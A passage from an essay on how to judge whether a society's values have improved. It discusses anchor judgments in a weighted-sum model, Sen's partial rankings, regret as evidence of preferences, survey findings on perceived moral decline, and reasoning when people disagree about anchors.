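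Suppose the surveys had also asked whether it is wrong to raise animals for food, and 5 percent said yes every time. Because that share never changed, this trait contributes nothing to any of the three steps, whatever its weight, so we can't infer its weight from any judgment about those steps. If the share later rises to 25 percent while acceptance of divorce falls slightly, the anchor won't help us decide whether values improved.

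New moral questions raise the same difficulty. No judgment about a past change directly settles whether parents should be allowed to edit their embryos' genes. To infer an answer from a judgment about the abolition of slavery, we would need a principle that covers both cases, and people who agree about abolition may disagree about the principle.

The anchors that people agree on most tend to be the least informative. Most people who call abolition progress mean that ending slavery was good in itself. In a weighted sum, that judgment determines only the sign of one weight. The anchor in the invented society limited $w$ because it was a judgment that a gain in one good thing outweighed a loss in another. Judgments about such trade-offs narrow the possibilities much more, but people who share the same values tend to disagree about them.

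Even with the anchor, we can rank only some of the society's value states. The second survey's values are better than the first's, and the third's are better than both. We can't rank the fourth survey's values against any of the others. They are better than the first survey's only if $w$ is below 2/3, the second's only if $w$ is below 5/8, and the third's only if $w$ is below 1/3. So we know that the society's values improved in two of the three steps, but we don't know whether they improved over the whole period.

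Sen (2016) argues in *Reason and Justice* that gaps in a ranking need not be a failure of reasoning. He calls an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option, and *maximal* if no other option is better. The values of the third and fourth surveys are both maximal, but neither is optimal. We can therefore reject a return to the values of the first or second survey without deciding between those of the third and fourth.

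Sen also distinguishes gaps that more information or thought might fill from gaps that would remain after all the reasoning we can do. In his example, a man named Ashraf can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. After careful thought, he may still be unable to rank the two outcomes or call them equally bad. Partial identification usually assumes that one number in the range is correct and that we don't know which. The calculation is the same if the invented society is more like Ashraf's case, but then there is no correct $w$, and the third step was neither progress nor decline.

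Someone who has to act may want more than a partial ranking. Lazzati and Metelli recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss. When $w$ is below 3/4, the third step changed the score by between −6.25 and +5. If the society could undo the step, it would lose at most 5 points by doing so and up to 6.25 by keeping it, so this rule narrowly favors undoing it. But these amounts depend on our decision to make the weights sum to 1. If we instead fix the weight on divorce at 1, as in the original example, the anchor allows any weight on parents up to 3, and the step changed the score by between −25 and +5. The rule then favors undoing it by a wide margin. The two conventions always agree about which steps were progress, so it is safer to report only which steps were progress.

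### Regret as a source of anchors

Jaeggi, who defines progress as a learning process, would rather not use anchors. Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, replies that identifying particular changes as progress is not inherently objectionable. Even if he is right, we need some way to choose anchors that doesn't simply repeat our prejudices.

In a post called *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong suggested assuming that the regret individuals feel and express is accurate information about what they want. In his example, someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. These statements fit a preference for either gift if we treat them as mere behavior, but if we assume that expressions of regret are accurate, we can conclude that the person prefers the sword.

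This still doesn't show that the person is rational. Someone who wanted the sword, wanted to lie about it and was hopeless at lying would say the same things. Watching the person try to get one of the gifts helps. If they repeatedly go after the sword and are pleased when they get it, the simplest explanation is that they want it and act rationally.

Context is harder to handle. A person who has just received a phone from a beloved relative may say they like it out of politeness. Armstrong considers asking people which expressions of regret are genuine. His follow-up, also called *Normative assumptions*, points out that this just uses some human statements to check others. People and cultures would also resolve inconsistencies among those statements differently.

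For a society, the corresponding assumption is that a change was progress if people later regret how things used to be, and a decline if they regret the change. This is weaker than assuming that later values are better, because people sometimes regret changes. In 2018, Pew Research Center asked 30,133 people in 27 countries about the previous two decades. People strongly favored greater gender equality. But in 24 countries, about half or more said that family ties had weakened, and at least half in each of those countries said this was bad. In the invented society, regret of this kind would support giving duty to parents a positive weight, but we couldn't infer the size of that weight from it.

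People's lack of regret about a change is weak evidence that the change was for the better, because people adapt to what they have. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman 2015) argues that a woman deciding whether to have a child can rely on what parents tell her, and considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad that their own children exist. Members of a society may similarly be glad of the changes that made them who they are, whether or not those changes were for the better. It seems more telling when people condemn something that benefited them, as when the descendants of slaveholders condemn slavery.

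The losers of a conflict may also leave nobody to express their regret. Suppose conquerors suppress a religion and raise the children of its followers in their own. The grandchildren may be glad that the old religion is gone. If the other side had won, the grandchildren might be just as glad of that outcome. *Whither Moral Progress?* warns against measuring progress by closeness to the present. Counting whatever the survivors don't regret as progress is much the same mistake. Surviving letters and petitions from the losing side can partly correct for this.

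### The illusion of moral decline

A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a person with "hyperregret disorder", who regrets every choice they make. We could learn nothing about what such a person wants from their regret. People's judgments about whether others are becoming less moral seem similarly uninformative.

*The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) analyzes 177 poll questions about how other people's morality had changed, which about 220,000 Americans answered between 1949 and 2019. On 84 percent of the questions, a majority said that morality had become worse, and this hardly varied with the year of the survey. In 59 other countries, a majority reported decline on 86 percent of 58 questions.

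If these people were right, reports of how others currently behave should also have worsened from one survey to the next. To check, Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 questions about current behavior that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart. Pollsters typically asked whether respondents had been assaulted or mugged in the past year, or had let a stranger go ahead of them in line. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 percent of the variation in the answers. So people reported a decline when asked to compare the present with the past, even though reports about the present had not worsened over time.

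Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people pay more attention to bad news about strangers and that bad memories fade faster than good ones, which would make the present look worse than the past even if nothing had changed. In one of their studies, Americans rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people had been at various times. The average rating was 5.05 for forty years before the respondent's birth, 5.14 for twenty years before it, 5.13 for the year of birth and 4.27 for 2021. Respondents apparently thought the decline began around the time they were born, whenever that was. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* describes a replication of this study that confirmed all four findings it tested.

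An anchor judgment combines a belief about what changed with a view about whether the change was good. Surveys can correct only the belief. Someone who says that values have declined because neighbors no longer help one another, for example, may be wrong about the neighbors. Mastroianni and Gilbert didn't try to correct views about whether a change was good, and they left out topics whose moral importance Americans disagree about, such as going to church. Their results therefore give no reason to dismiss someone who knows how attitudes to divorce have changed and thinks the change was bad.

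Respondents were less pessimistic about some specific changes. For example, 59 percent said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 50 percent said the same about gay people. Since people tend to see decline where there is none, that bias is less likely to explain a judgment that something improved, which modestly supports such anchors. Mastroianni and Gilbert go further and make an anchor judgment of their own, describing these as issues on which social progress has "clearly been made".

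Broad judgments about moral change also depend on who is in power. In May 2026, 80 percent of Americans said that the country's moral values were getting worse, according to Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Moral Values Hits New Low*. Among Republicans, the share fell from 97 percent in 2023 to 39 percent in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, then rose to 67 percent in 2026.

Asking about a longer period doesn't solve the problem. PRRI's *Trump's Unprecedented Actions Deepen Asymmetric Divides* (2025) reports a survey on whether American culture and way of life had mostly changed for the better or the worse since the 1950s. The share of Democrats who said "better" fell from 68 percent in 2024 to 57 percent in 2025. One more year should barely affect a comparison across seven decades, so some respondents were probably reacting to current politics. Judgments about a particular change,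 such as the end of legal segregation, should be better anchors than judgments about how a whole country has fared.

### When people disagree about anchors

We could treat everyone's anchor judgments as true and keep only the criteria that satisfy all of them. Lazzati and Metelli combine evidence about a person's reward in this way, using each piece to rule out some candidates. This works well when the judgments are compatible, but it leaves no criterion when they conflict.

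Alternatively, we can separately work out what follows from each person's assumptions and report only the conclusions they share. In the table, four people judge the invented society, joining the discussion one at a time. They all accept that both traits are good and that a weighted sum is the right kind of criterion.

| Person who joins | Anchor judgments | Implied $w$ | Steps that everyone so far counts as progress |
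|---|---|---|---|
| Reformer | The third step was progress | Below 1/3 | All three |
| Moderate | The first step was progress | Below 3/4 | First and second |
| Conservative | The first step was a decline, but the second was progress | Between 3/4 and 4/5 | Second |
| Traditionalist | The second step was a decline | Above 4/5 | None |

As more people are included, there are fewer changes they all agree on. All four would still welcome a change that increased both acceptance of divorce and duty to parents, but no such change happened in this society.

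Sen is more hopeful about agreement. Adam Smith, the Marquis de Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft all argued for the abolition of slavery without needing a shared picture of a perfectly just society. Smith, for instance, would probably have wanted a larger role for markets than Wollstonecraft. In *Unlocatable Justice*, a review of Sen's *The Idea of Justice*, Bénicourt (2010) objects that people with different views of justice will agree only where their rankings happen to overlap, and that nothing guarantees they will agree about famine or genocide any more than about income tax.

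Sen compared judging justice to comparing the heights of two mountains, which we can do without knowing that Everest is the tallest. Bénicourt answers that everyone measures mountains by height, whereas people who disagree about justice disagree about what to measure. This criticism of the analogy seems right, but it doesn't show that the overlap between people's rankings is always small. They can find out how large it is by stating their assumptions and working out what follows.

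The overlap also depends on whom we include. PRRI found that 80 percent of Americans consider empathy the foundation of a healthy society, while 16 percent consider it a dangerous emotion that makes it harder to build a society guided by God's truth. If we required unanimity, we couldn't even say that a society improves when its members come to value empathy more. If we also included the slaveholders of 1800, we couldn't call abolition progress. Leaving them out is a normative assumption, though one that almost everyone would want to make.

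Researchers could also choose the participants or anchors that give the answer they want. Manski calls this "conflating science and advocacy" and lists it among the bad habits of policy analysis. To guard against it, researchers can show how the conclusions change when they leave out each person or anchor in turn. In the invented society, leaving out the traditionalist restores agreement that the second step was progress, while leaving out the reformer changes nothing.
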